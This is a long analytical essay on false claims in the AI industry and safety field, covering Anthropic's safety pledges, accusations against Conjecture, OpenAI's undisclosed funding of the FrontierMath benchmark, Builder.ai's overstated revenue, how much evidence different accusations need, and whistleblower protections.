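The charge about racing is one of recklessness, or perhaps hypocrisy, and could be true even if nobody lied. A company can sincerely believe that a technology is dangerous and that the world is safer if that company builds it first. Amodei has argued something close to this for years. He may be wrong, and a false belief of that kind could do more harm than a false statement, but it has little bearing on whether to believe Anthropic's description of a safeguard.

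The claim about branding comes closer to misrepresentation. "Safety company" is vague enough to be puffery, but the promise to pause was specific, and if it attracted staff or money, Anthropic gained from it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to make safety "something on which AI companies compete" and that "we remain true to our vision".

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). They include Nobel laureates, safety campaigners and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Agreement among people who usually disagree is harder to dismiss as factional, though some signatories have founded other AI companies. But most signatories have presumably seen the same public documents as everyone else, so their signatures add little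 evidence about what Anthropic's leaders knew or intended.

### Founders or institutions

Some people would say that focusing on individuals is a mistake because a company's incentives matter more than its founder's character, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a retreat across the industry, and reports that companies which once broadly prohibited military work have since pursued it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, says he can recall only one exception to the rule that they abandon demanding safety promises when the time comes to keep them. When companies with very different founders drop similar promises, competition is probably a better explanation than character.

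People should therefore discount any developer's promise to do something very expensive later, even if they admire the person making it. Competition might push a company into releasing a model without a safeguard, but it doesn't excuse a false statement about what the company has done, because the company can still admit that the safeguard is missing. So a founder's honesty matters more for judging reports about the present than promises about the future.

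Anthropic's incentives are also changing. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, McQue (2026) reports that critics see the company's stock-market listing as a test of whether it puts safety ahead of commercial success. An honest founder may have less freedom to announce bad news when it could cut the company's market value by billions, and outsiders should allow for this even if they trusted the company when it was private.

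Good institutions can reduce the need to trust a founder, for example by giving an evaluator access that the founder cannot withdraw. But founders help to build the institutions that are supposed to restrain them, and the research on luxury spending suggests that a board's monitoring can weaken under the wrong leader. Outsiders can ask whether a board has ever overruled the founder on something important, and what happened next. OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, and most of the directors who voted to do so soon lost their seats.

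## What false claims cost safety organisations, and how they can guard against them

Safety organisations often ask people to believe warnings that are hard to check, so they have a lot to lose from false claims. Some are accused of misrepresenting themselves, while others rely on or endorse somebody else's false claim. An organisation can prevent the first problem by being careful about what it says, but to prevent the second it has to find out what its funders and partners have left out.

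### The charges against Conjecture

Conjecture was a London start-up that researched alignment. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in late 2021 as a business rather than a charity, partly so that it could raise money quickly. It raised about $10 million from investors in 2022 and grew to at least 22 staff. It also sought money from funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and pays for much of the research on AI safety. Conjecture therefore had to appeal both to investors who wanted a return and to funders who wanted safer AI.

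In June 2023 two anonymous authors published a long attack on the company in their series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. One described themselves as a technical safety researcher with more than four years' experience, the other as a non-technical member of the community. They thought signing would be professionally unwise, and told readers not to assume they were unbiased.

The critics' most serious charge was that Leahy, the chief executive, told each audience what it would find most compelling. One experienced researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors Conjecture was very interested in making products, when its main focus was safety. The critics later added that several sources had described a much more product-focused pitch to venture capitalists than to effective altruists. These sources had spoken either to the investors or to Conjecture leaders involved in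 the negotiations. The critics did not claim that Leahy had hidden his interest in safety from investors, which would have been difficult because he often talked about it in public.

The critics also said that Conjecture presented itself to governments as a group of experts with stature in the safety community, "when in reality they are not", and that its outreach was damaging policymakers' goodwill toward the field. Their sources for these claims had asked for confidentiality, which the critics acknowledged made it hard for Conjecture to respond.

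### The GPT-2 replication

Another charge concerned Leahy's version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. In 2019 OpenAI was withholding the largest GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours building his own on computers that Google lent him. He announced it in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* and said he would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

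The post listed several "minor" differences from OpenAI's model. Leahy had used a different training algorithm, collected his own text and guessed how OpenAI had fed text into the model. He also mentioned that he hadn't seen much reason to separate training data from test data, and had trained the model on all the longer documents. An expert reader could have worked out from this that his test scores might be contaminated.

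He soon published a correction. In *Addendum*, Leahy wrote that his code for measuring performance was flawed, that training and test data had mixed, and that he had used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. His sample texts came from a version of the model about halfway through its training, and he had not taken the time to evaluate the finished one. With OpenAI's help, he gave scores for both models on three standard tests:

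| Test (lower is better) | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 2.3 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 12.7 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 | 5.5 |

These scores are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten does as well, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely next words. On LAMBADA, OpenAI's model scored about nine and Leahy's about 109. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest version, which had less than a tenth as many parameters.

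A reasonable check would have caught most of these errors, so Leahy was careless at best. But he listed them himself and published figures that made his work look bad, whereas Reflection 70B's developers took about a month to publish revised scores. The critics gave him credit for admitting the mistakes, though they saw them as part of a continuing lack of rigour. The episode is weak evidence that he misled investors three years later. If anything, the correction counts slightly in his favour, although OpenAI had helped with the measurements and the poor scores might have come out anyway.

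### Conjecture's reply and what readers can check

The critics sent Conjecture a draft before publishing. Its leaders called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it line by line. They objected that the critics had attacked strategies the company had already dropped, and had obscured the details of private conversations so thoroughly that Conjecture could not respond. They thought the disagreement was really about strategy, because Conjecture had criticised effective altruists for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic. They conceded that their research output had been weak.

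Conjecture also accused the critics of using confidential discussions it had held in August 2022 with the charitable FTX Future Fund and about 15 people who helped choose its grants. It offered to publish them if the other participants agreed. The critics replied that more than 90% of the post was based on public information and their own opinions, and that the charges of misrepresentation had not come from those discussions.

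They removed one reference to a private conversation and some details of Conjecture's growth plans, softened the tone, and made it clearer that Leahy had admitted his errors over GPT-2. After publication, they also encouraged readers to ask other people about the charges of misrepresentation and draw their own conclusions. They recorded these later edits in a dated list.

Readers disagreed about the critique. One commenter, who had talked to current and former staff, thought Leahy was very direct with investors about reducing the risk of human extinction, but admitted that sources were giving incompatible accounts and could not say who was right. A friend of Leahy's who had worked with some of the founders shared the critics' frustration with the research but not their view of his character. Another reader strongly disagreed with much of the critique but thought the section on Leahy's character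 was probably its most important part.

| Charge | Evidence offered | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leahy overstated his GPT-2 replication | His own posts and the corrected scores | Yes |
| He changed his mind about releasing language models | Dated posts and releases | Yes |
| Conjecture told investors and safety funders different things | Unnamed sources | Not without the pitch documents |
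| It overstated its standing to governments | Unnamed sources | Not without a record of the meetings |

Readers can check only two of the charges, and those are the less serious ones. Leahy favoured releasing models in 2021 and adopted one of the industry's strictest secrecy policies in 2022, but changing one's mind is not misrepresentation.

Checking whether Conjecture's 2022 investor presentation contradicts its application to the Future Fund could settle much of the charge about investors. A difference in emphasis would not be enough, because a company that plans to pay for safety research by selling software can reasonably say more about the software to investors. It would be misrepresentation to tell investors that most of the staff would build products and tell safety funders that most would do research. The critics guessed that about a third of the team was working on products in 2023,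 which is compatible with either claim.

The charge about governments is partly a disagreement over what an expert is. When a reader asked what "experts with stature" meant, the critics said they ranked Conjecture below several other groups because they thought its research was poor. A researcher at an academic safety lab replied that an expert who advises governments mainly needs to understand the problem and know the range of opinion in the field. This researcher thought Leahy did decently by that standard, and that closer to ten people than a hundred were clearly more expert. It would have been plainly false to claim a post or a paper that did not exist, or to present a disputed view as the consensus, but the critics gave no example of either.

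In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. Outsiders can infer little from the closure about the 2023 accusations, since many start-ups close for reasons unrelated to honesty.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed funder

Epoch AI is a research group that measures progress in AI, and many people who work on safety rely on its figures. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. It kept the problems private, and the press explained that this would stop AI companies from training on them. Existing models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved slightly over 25%, as Fortune (2025) reported.

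OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the answers. The first four versions of Epoch AI's paper did not mention OpenAI. In the fifth, released on the day of the o3 announcement, Epoch AI thanked the company for its "support in creating the benchmark" but did not explain that this support included money or that OpenAI had access to the problems.

A contractor on the project drew attention to this in January 2025 in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI had asked the mathematicians to sign confidentiality agreements and not to email the problems or work on them in certain online tools, in case they leaked to AI companies, but OpenAI already had them. According to The Decoder's summary of the post in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the mathematicians believed that only Epoch AI would use their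 work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see all the questions and all but 50 of the answers. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it may not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written consent. Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only in time for the launch of o3.

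The contract only partly explains Epoch AI's silence, because it did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI told some of them but not others. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, apologised and wrote that openness with contributors should have been "a non-negotiable part of our agreement".

This was misrepresentation by omission, because the contributors decided whether to take part with a false impression of who would see their work. The omission does not show that o3's score was false. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and OpenAI denied using them to guide o3's development. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score was legitimate but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. People who cited the 25% as an independent result were relying on Epoch AI's name,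 but OpenAI had run the test itself.

A promise not to train on the problems also leaves other uses open. Several readers pointed out that a developer could test dozens of small experimental models on the benchmark and keep whichever design scored best. Rival companies could not do this. This possibility also mattered to contributors who thought they were building an early warning of dangerous abilities and would not have wanted to help create them. One reader still thought the benchmark probably did more good than harm, because it showed the world how fast AI was improving.

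The apology itself needed some correction. In it, Besiroglu referred to a hold-out set, unseen by OpenAI, that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But the lead mathematician said at about the same time that Epoch AI was still developing the set. Epoch AI confirmed this in a fuller account and added that OpenAI would receive the questions.

A hold-out set of 50 problems is also rather small. Suppose a model scores 25% on the 250 problems whose answers OpenAI has. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the gap if the model solved only two of the other 50 (4%), but could easily explain it if the model solved eight (16%). The hold-out set could therefore expose a score that depended heavily on access to the answers, but it could miss a moderate advantage.

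Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to make this information public. When readers then asked about another benchmark it was developing, an employee replied that the benchmark would probably stay private "to the extent this is feasible for us", and was candid that this was not a commitment on Epoch AI's behalf. Even as a commitment, the phrase would have ruled out little, as a reader showed by immediately asking whether keeping FrontierMath private had been "feasible" in the same sense.

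### What the damage amounts to

According to the critics, Conjecture's attempt to raise money from effective altruists had largely failed before their critique appeared, and the company had slowed its growth as a result. The critique advised funders to give Conjecture nothing until it had dealt with the critics' concerns. That advice can't have caused the earlier failure, but private doubts of the same kind may have contributed to it.

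The clearest financial loss came from outside the AI industry. The Future Fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had promised grants to many people working on AI safety. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants. Some groups that had already received money had to consider whether FTX's creditors could reclaim it. A year later, a jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The grantees had made no false claims, and few of them could have audited an exchange whose professional investors had also missed the fraud. Bankman-Fried had also invested in Conjecture.

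The effect on recruitment is harder to establish. The critics advised people to work at most other safety organisations instead of Conjecture, and one commenter worried that inexperienced job-seekers would simply follow this advice. Neither side gave application figures. Several of Conjecture's researchers had already left, but the critics linked some of those departures to a change in its research, not to dishonesty. In the FrontierMath case, readers said some mathematicians would have refused to take part if they had known about OpenAI's involvement. Nobody counted how many, but all the contributors who didn't know lost the chance to make that choice.

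There is even less evidence about access to policymakers. The critics had heard that Conjecture's outreach was reducing goodwill, but they identified no official who had stopped listening. Five months after the critique, Leahy attended the first AI Safety Summit in Britain by invitation, and he later testified before Canada's House of Commons, so the charges evidently did not end his access. They may still have made some officials more sceptical, which would be hard to detect because officials rarely announce such doubts.

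Most worryingly, people might stop believing accurate warnings. Someone who learns that a safety organisation exaggerated its expertise might discount what it says about dangerous models, much as a founder's false claims about customers reduce trust in the company's safeguards. They might also start to doubt organisations that exaggerated nothing. The critics feared that alarmist outreach by Conjecture would make the risk of extinction less credible, which is plausible, but they did not measure this effect. Researchers could test for it by showing two groups of officials the same accurate warning, telling only one group that the warning's author had exaggerated before, and comparing how many in each group believed it.

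An accusation from unnamed sources can also damage an honest organisation that has no way to clear itself. Yet the critics hid their names because they feared for their careers, in a field where funders, employers and friends are often the same people. If everyone is that cautious, a false claim can go unchallenged for years, even among people who privately doubt it.

### Before funding, partnering or endorsing

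A funder should ask a safety start-up for its investor presentation, and an investor should ask for its grant applications. Both should ask the founder the same numerical question, such as what share of staff will work on products next year. An answer like "We care about both safety and products" fits almost any plan, but a founder who gives 30% in one document and 80% in another needs to explain the difference. If the founder can't share a document because it contains a customer's secrets, they can remove the customer's name and leave in the staffing plan.

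Anyone who relies on private warnings about an organisation should find out whether the sources are independent, because three people who repeat one investor's story amount to one source. A funder can also tell the organisation what it is accused of, without naming anyone, and ask for the document that would disprove the accusation.

Before joining a project, a contributor can ask whether it has any undisclosed funders. A reader of the FrontierMath post suggested that organisations should answer such questions with "yes", "no" or "can't reply". This would let an organisation bound by a confidentiality clause avoid lying without revealing the funder. A mathematician who heard "can't reply" in the summer of 2024 would have known to ask more before handing over any problems. But "can't reply" is informative only if organisations with no undisclosed funders reliably say "no". Some contracts may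 also forbid a party from admitting that the contract exists, so an organisation would need to object before signing.

Safety organisations should also put access terms in writing. One FrontierMath contributor doubted that a written promise not to train on the problems would be much more reassuring than a verbal one, since nobody outside OpenAI could check it. Another reader replied that breaking a written promise would be a bigger legal risk if an employee later exposed it. Both were probably right, and the safest course is not to hand over the material at all. Epoch AI could have run the tests itself and sent OpenAI only the scores, if it had found a funder willing to accept those terms. Finding one might have been difficult, because Epoch AI had approached several potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, and one reader estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000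 and $2 million.

An organisation that endorses a result should say what it checked. Epoch AI could have said in December 2024: "We produced these problems with OpenAI's money. OpenAI has most of the answers and ran this test itself. We have not yet verified the score." That would have left little for a contractor to expose. Evaluators face the same problem when a developer cites their involvement. Conjecture complained in its reply that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested GPT-4, had helped make the model look safer than it was. An evaluator can reduce that risk by agreeing with the developer in advance that any mention of the evaluation's findings will also include its limitations.

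Few charities can investigate a large donor as thoroughly as a bank could, so they need protection in case the donor is a fraud. A group that spends $100,000 a month and keeps $600,000 in reserve has six months to find new money if its main funder disappears. It should not rely on a grant to hire people or sign leases until the money has arrived.

### The organisation's own claims

A safety organisation should write one account of its plans, finances and staff, and base every pitch on it. Pitches can stress different parts for different audiences, but nobody who reads one should be surprised by another. Conjecture could have told everyone that it was a safety company, that it intended to sell software to pay for its research, and roughly how many people worked on each. Some investors would have lost interest, but they were the ones most likely to complain later.

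In meetings with officials, it is better to list posts held and papers published, which officials can check, than to claim standing in the field. The speaker should also mention which of their views other researchers dispute, so that an official who later hears the opposite from an equally serious researcher has no reason to feel misled.

The first invitation to contributors should name the funders and state the access terms, so that people can consider them before agreeing to take part. An acknowledgement in the fifth version of a paper comes too late for anyone who has already done the work. If the terms change, the people who agreed to the old ones need to hear about it directly.

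Anyone making a claim should say how confident they are and what evidence they have. The critics thought Conjecture often sounded more confident in its theories than its evidence justified. Several readers made the same complaint about the critics, and asked them to separate what they knew from what they suspected. A statement such as "Two people who attended the meeting told us this, and we have seen no documents" would have helped readers more than an unexplained reference to "credible complaints".

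When a claim turns out to be wrong, whoever made it should publish a dated correction with the original claim, showing the old figure beside the new one. Leahy's table of scores is a good example, because readers can quickly see how far the model fell short. The critics' dated list of edits is another. Silent edits are much worse, even when they make a page more accurate, because people who relied on the earlier version never learn that it changed.

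In its reply to the critics, Conjecture suggested a common questionnaire that every AI organisation would answer, "so that there is as little ambiguity in their plans as possible", and offered to help create and maintain it. The suggestion was convenient for a company that wanted to avoid answering a particular set of charges, but it is still a good one. If every organisation had to state its funders, who can see its data, how its staff divide their time and what would make it change course, readers could compare the answers across organisations and with those the same organisation gave a year earlier.

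If organisations published dated answers to a questionnaire, any investor could notice when a founder told them a different story. Organisations could still lie, since they would fill it in themselves. Someone would also have to keep the questions specific, because "How do you balance profit and safety?" invites puffery. Large funders could make the questionnaire work by refusing to consider applicants who had not answered it, provided that the funders answered it too.

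## Acting on a suspected false claim

Suppose the founder of the invoice company claims 95% automation, and an investor finds out that contractors handled most of last month's payments. The investor has good reason to be suspicious but doesn't yet know whether the founder lied. The software may have broken down that month, the contractors may have been checking payments the software had already made, or the founder may have trusted a bad figure from an engineer. The investor should write these explanations down before contacting the company, because it is harder to take them seriously after deciding that someone is a fraud.

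The next step is to ask a question whose answer would depend on which explanation is true. If the software broke down, the contractors should have worked far fewer hours in other months. If they were only checking, the software should have finished each payment before a contractor opened it, and the log should record this. A good question is "How many hours did contractors spend on payments in each of the last six months, and what did they do?" Payroll and shift records can confirm or refute the answer. Asking "Is the 95% accurate?" would be less useful, because both honest and dishonest founders would say yes.

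The investor should save dated copies of the slides, emails and web pages before questioning the founder, because asking warns them. Prosecutors allege that Nate's founder told his call-centre workers to remove the company from their social media, according to Cohen and colleagues. Employees need to be more careful about what they copy, because taking a company's files can breach a contract or the law. An investigator may need only a note of where a document is and who wrote it.

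A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Suppose an accusation has a 10% chance of being true, and a witness is four times as likely to make it when it is true as when it is false. One witness raises the chance to 31%, two independent witnesses to 64% and three to 88%. If a hundred people only repeat what the first witness said, the chance stays at 31%. Unnamed witnesses may well be independent, but readers can't tell, which was a problem in the dispute over Conjecture.

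### How much proof each step needs

Whether 31% is enough depends on what the investor means to do and who would suffer if the suspicion were wrong.

Fairly weak evidence of fraud can be enough reason not to invest. Suppose a $1 million investment would gain $300,000 on average if the company is honest and lose everything if it isn't. The investment loses money on average once the chance of fraud exceeds 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or about 23%. At 31%, the investor should decline, and can do so without accusing anyone.

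A private warning can do more harm than an open accusation, because the founder may lose several deals without ever hearing what was said. The person giving the warning should pass on what they observed rather than a conclusion such as "He's a fraud." A colleague can check a statement like "The payroll shows 4,000 contractor hours in March, and nobody has explained them."

Publishing an accusation affects customers and employees who did nothing wrong, and a later correction rarely reaches everyone who read the accusation. Libel law varies by country. In the United States, a public figure who sues must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, while a private person can often win by proving carelessness. In England, the publisher usually has to prove that the statement was substantially true or rely on another defence, such as public interest.

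Prosecutors need only probable cause to obtain an indictment, which is why an indictment is weak evidence of guilt compared with a conviction.

| Step | Evidence needed | A fair way to put it |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to invest | A serious doubt that the founder hasn't resolved | "We have decided not to invest" |
| Warning a colleague | A specific observation | "The payroll doesn't fit the automation figure" |
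| Reporting to a regulator | A reasonable belief that someone broke the law | "These records suggest that investors received a false figure" |
| Publishing | Documents or independent witnesses, plus the company's reply | "Company records show that contractors entered most payments" |
| Winning a civil fraud case | Proof that each part of the claim is more likely than not | "The court found the company liable" |
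| Convicting someone | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | "A jury convicted the founder" |

### What employees said about Builder.ai in 2019

Builder.ai was a London start-up that promised to make building an app as easy as ordering a pizza. It collapsed in 2025 after several accusations, which varied widely in reliability. The most famous accusation was also the least reliable.

*AI Startup Boom Raises Questions of Exaggerated Tech Savvy* (Purnell and Olson, 2019), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that several current and former employees of the company, then called Engineer.ai, thought it exaggerated its AI to attract customers and investors. According to Inc42's *AI-Driven Or Sham?*, its founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, had claimed on stage in 2018 that software built 82% of the previous year's apps by itself within an hour. But company documents showed that it used no AI to assemble code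 and relied on human engineers in India and elsewhere for most of the work. It had allegedly started developing the necessary technology only two months earlier.

The company replied that its website calculated prices and timelines autonomously, partly with natural language processing, and that a decision tree assigned work to developers. Employees said that the calculations used conventional software and that a decision tree isn't AI. The second point is partly a dispute over definitions, and a careful journalist would not call someone a liar because of it. Whether software assembled the code is a question of fact, and the report drew on both documents and witnesses to address it. "Exaggerates" was about as strong a word as this evidence supported.

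A former executive, Robert Holdheim, sued the same year. He alleged that the company had fired him for raising its problems, and that it kept two sets of books, one with false numbers for investors and one with the real numbers. PYMNTS's *Builder.ai Ex-Finance Chief Subpoenaed by US Grand Jury* reports that the company denied this and settled. A settlement doesn't show who was right, but later investors had an obvious reason to ask whether the numbers they were shown were real. The company had raised $29.5 million the year before the newspaper report. By the time it failed it had raised about $445 million, so most of its investors' money came in after both warnings were public.

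### The revenue that brought it down

Builder.ai collapsed because of its sales figures. While seeking an emergency loan in 2024, it told lenders that it expected sales of $220 million that year. Sun, in *Startup Builder.ai overestimated sales by 300% to key creditors*, describes what followed, citing people familiar with the matter. Duggal, the chief executive, asked for more money in December, which alerted the board, and a new check found that sales were heading for about $100 million. By February the board had forced him out and appointed an independent auditor, who put the figure at about $50 million. The lenders then seized about $37 million in cash.

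The $220 million was a forecast, and a forecast can be badly wrong without being dishonest. But the company also cut its figure for 2023 sales from $180 million to roughly $45 million, according to Financial Times reporting quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*. Those sales had already happened when the company reported them, so the cut is much stronger evidence of misrepresentation, though it doesn't show who knew the first figure was wrong.

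In March 2025, when former employees alleged that the company had inflated its sales by more than 20% on several occasions, the new chief executive, Manpreet Ratia, suggested that customer discounts might explain the difference. Discounts were a reasonable innocent explanation for a 20% gap, but they would have had to average 75% to explain the later cut to the 2023 sales figure. Ratia also said he could not yet call the figures inaccurate and would wait for the audit, which was the right answer at that stage.

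Several news outlets also reported an allegation that Builder.ai and the Indian company VerSe Innovation had billed each other for services that did not exist. VerSe's co-founder called the claim that his company had inflated its revenue "absolutely baseless and false", according to BusinessCloud (2025).

### The 700 engineers

According to a widely repeated story, Builder.ai's AI was really 700 engineers in India who answered customers while posing as a chatbot. The Financial Times traced the story to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no record of reporting. A finance writer then shared it with more than 500,000 LinkedIn followers, and dozens of news outlets ran it.

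The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, was among them. A week later, its author interviewed former Builder.ai engineers and published a correction. About 15 engineers had built the company's code generator, which sent requests to two language models, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. The generator took a few minutes to produce code, and the newsletter points out that a person without AI would have needed perhaps 10 to 30 minutes. It adds that by 2024 anybody trying to fake such a tool would have used a language model.

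Builder.ai had about 300 engineers of its own, and another 500 to 1,000 built apps for its customers through outsourcing firms in several countries. According to the newsletter, the figure of 700 probably came from this second group. Builder.ai had not hidden the outsourced engineers entirely, since its 2021 advertising mentioned a "network of geeks". Duggal's lawyer told BusinessCloud that the platform's mixture of engineers and automation was publicly known.

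The former engineers have a reason to favour this version because they fear for their careers. Still, they gave details that other former staff could contradict, whereas the original post offered no evidence. Their account describes a product that the company announced in late 2023, so it doesn't rebut the 2019 report. It refutes only the claim that people were posing as the AI, and doesn't settle whether Builder.ai's marketing gave customers a fair idea of how much of the work people did.

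Some outlets made the story less accurate as they repeated it. Ganguly wrote in *London-based AI-powered startup caught with human developers from India writing code* that the company used no AI at all. Tech.co's *AI Chatbot Turns Out to Be 700 Engineers in India* misreported the $220 million forecast as money that Builder.ai had told investors it had already made. Dexerto's *Builder.io in PR nightmare after AI rival exposed* describes how Builder.io, an unrelated company, had to defend itself because of its similar name. A reporter could have avoided most of this by calling two former employees. BusinessCloud amended its article in October 2025, months after the collapse, to add Duggal's denial that there had been little or no automation.

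### Charges since the collapse

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan asked Builder.ai for its accounting policies and customer list in the weeks before it failed, according to Bloomberg's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025). In August 2025 the FBI subpoenaed a former finance chief, Andres Elizondo, at an airport near Dallas. The subpoena mentioned wire fraud, securities fraud and conspiracy. Accounting Today's *Builder.ai ex-CFO subpoenaed for auditor communications* cites a person familiar with Elizondo's situation, who said Elizondo was not a suspect and was cooperating. Prosecutors had charged nobody by October 2025, and Laffaz's *India’s ED Files Criminal Complaint Against Builder.ai Founder Sachin Dev Duggal* (2026) reports that they still had not by April 2026. No charges over the company's revenue appear to have followed since.

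Duggal faces an accusation in India, but it concerns an earlier venture. In April 2026 the Enforcement Directorate, the Indian agency that investigates money laundering, alleged that he was the main beneficiary of money siphoned from Videocon, a bankrupt electronics group, mostly between 2011 and 2014. He had not yet been formally accused, because a court still had to accept the complaint. His representative expected the court to dismiss "these baseless charges".

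The headline of Crosby (2026), *UK Builder.ai Founder Charged In India Over Siphoned Funds*, was premature, although the text beneath it correctly described a criminal complaint. Coyle and Rubenfeld (2026), published the same day, used the safer word "claim" in the headline *Builder.ai's UK founder faces fraud claim in India*. Anyone who read only Crosby's headline might have concluded that a court had charged Duggal over Builder.ai's sales, but no court had yet charged him, and the complaint was not about sales.

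### Reports of cases that may not exist

A language model can write a convincing account of a prosecution that never happened, with a judge, a docket number and a remorseful quotation. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Machine-written news articles usually get less scrutiny than legal briefs, and other sites may copy them within hours. If someone later asks a model about the company in such an article, its search may return several articles that seem to agree.

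The court record is the place to check an American fraud case. Nate's criminal case, for example, is number 25-cr-00157 in the Southern District of New York, and anyone can look it up in PACER, the federal courts' online records system. Prosecutors also announce most large fraud cases. An announcement by the Department of Justice (2026) about an unrelated share fraud, last updated on 11 June, names the three prosecutors in charge, carries the release number 26-166 and describes the charges as "merely accusations". A forger could imitate all of these details, so it is safer to read the release on the department's own website than to trust a copy.

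So far, no public court record appears to support a June 2026 story about a company called Synthetix Mind. The story could still be true, since a judge can seal a case and a docket may list only a defendant's personal name. But until a docket or an official announcement turns up, the evidence is too weak to use the story as an example of AI fraud or to accuse anyone named in it.

### Who exposes false claims

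The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied the frauds that came to light at large, listed American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%, and no single group exposed most of them. These percentages may differ for start-ups, which are smaller and have no traded stock for short sellers to bet against.

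A similar mix of people uncovered the AI cases. An employee exposed Kubient's invented test results, journalists first questioned Nate's automation, and a short seller went through iLearningEngines's filings. Investors caught Joonko and AllHere. At Builder.ai, employees gave the first warning, but a request for more money led the board to check the sales.

People can expose only what they can see. Three former Builder.ai engineers told The Pragmatic Engineer that they had noticed no warning signs and had found Microsoft's investment reassuring. They knew how the code generator worked but could not see the sales ledger. An engineer is probably the best source on an automation rate, and a finance clerk on revenue. Customers know what they paid and whether the product worked, but they rarely know how many other customers there are.

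Auditors see a company's accounts, but their independence needs checking too. The partner who signed off the accounts of a British Builder.ai affiliate from 2020 to 2023 had earlier spent several years as a director of another company that Duggal ran. His firm, PKF Littlejohn, told Bloomberg that he had taken the directorship only to make sure the accounts were filed on time and did not know Duggal personally. The firm also said it had never audited the American company under scrutiny, and its lawyer understood that neither the firm nor the partner was under investigation.

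People who speak up are likely to meet resistance. After the Financial Times quoted former employees who criticised Builder.ai in 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel challenged the newspaper's reporting. Builder.ai's bankruptcy filing listed Quinn Emanuel, a crisis public relations agency and a private intelligence firm among its creditors. The filing doesn't show what the intelligence firm did, and an accused company is entitled to hire lawyers. But a single former employee can rarely match that spending, which is a good reason to go to a regulator or an experienced reporter instead of posting the accusation alone.

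### Where to report, and who has protection

The SEC handles reports of false statements to investors. Its whistleblower programme pays 10% to 30% of the money collected when original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. People can report anonymously if a lawyer represents them. The main federal law against retaliation for such reports protects only people who have reported to the SEC in writing, so an employee who tells only their boss may have a weaker claim if the company then fires them.

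The FTC takes complaints about false advertising but pays no rewards. State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer laws, as Texas did with Pieces Technologies, and may be more interested than a federal agency in a case that affects a local hospital or school district.

A confidentiality agreement doesn't prevent any of these reports. SEC rules forbid companies from enforcing, or threatening to enforce, such an agreement to stop someone from contacting the agency about a possible violation, and the SEC has fined companies just for having employees sign terms that would discourage such contact. A 2016 federal law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected crime or other violation. This protection matters at AI companies because almost any useful evidence about a model might count as a trade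 secret.

California's SB 53 added protection for some AI workers in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish or silence covered employees who report a breach of the law, or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who notices a false safety claim would have to rely on California's general protection for employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government.

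These protections mostly cover reports to officials. An employee who gives the same document to a newspaper or posts it online takes a much bigger legal risk, and should talk to a lawyer first.

### What happened to the accused

The SEC's first AI-washing penalties, in March 2024, were small. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, according to Quinn Emanuel. The two investment advisers had allegedly advertised AI they didn't have, and they settled without admitting or denying the findings. Presto, in a later case, paid no penalty. Kubient's founder received a year and a day in prison, but he had fabricated test results.

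Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, waived extradition from Spain and is free on a $250,000 bond. Quinn Emanuel described his case in June 2026 as the first over AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement. Pretrial motions were due in September, and the court had set a status conference for 5 November. Nobody appears to have reported what happened at the conference, so the last known position is his plea of not guilty. The SEC's separate civil suit has moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him with papers in Spain.

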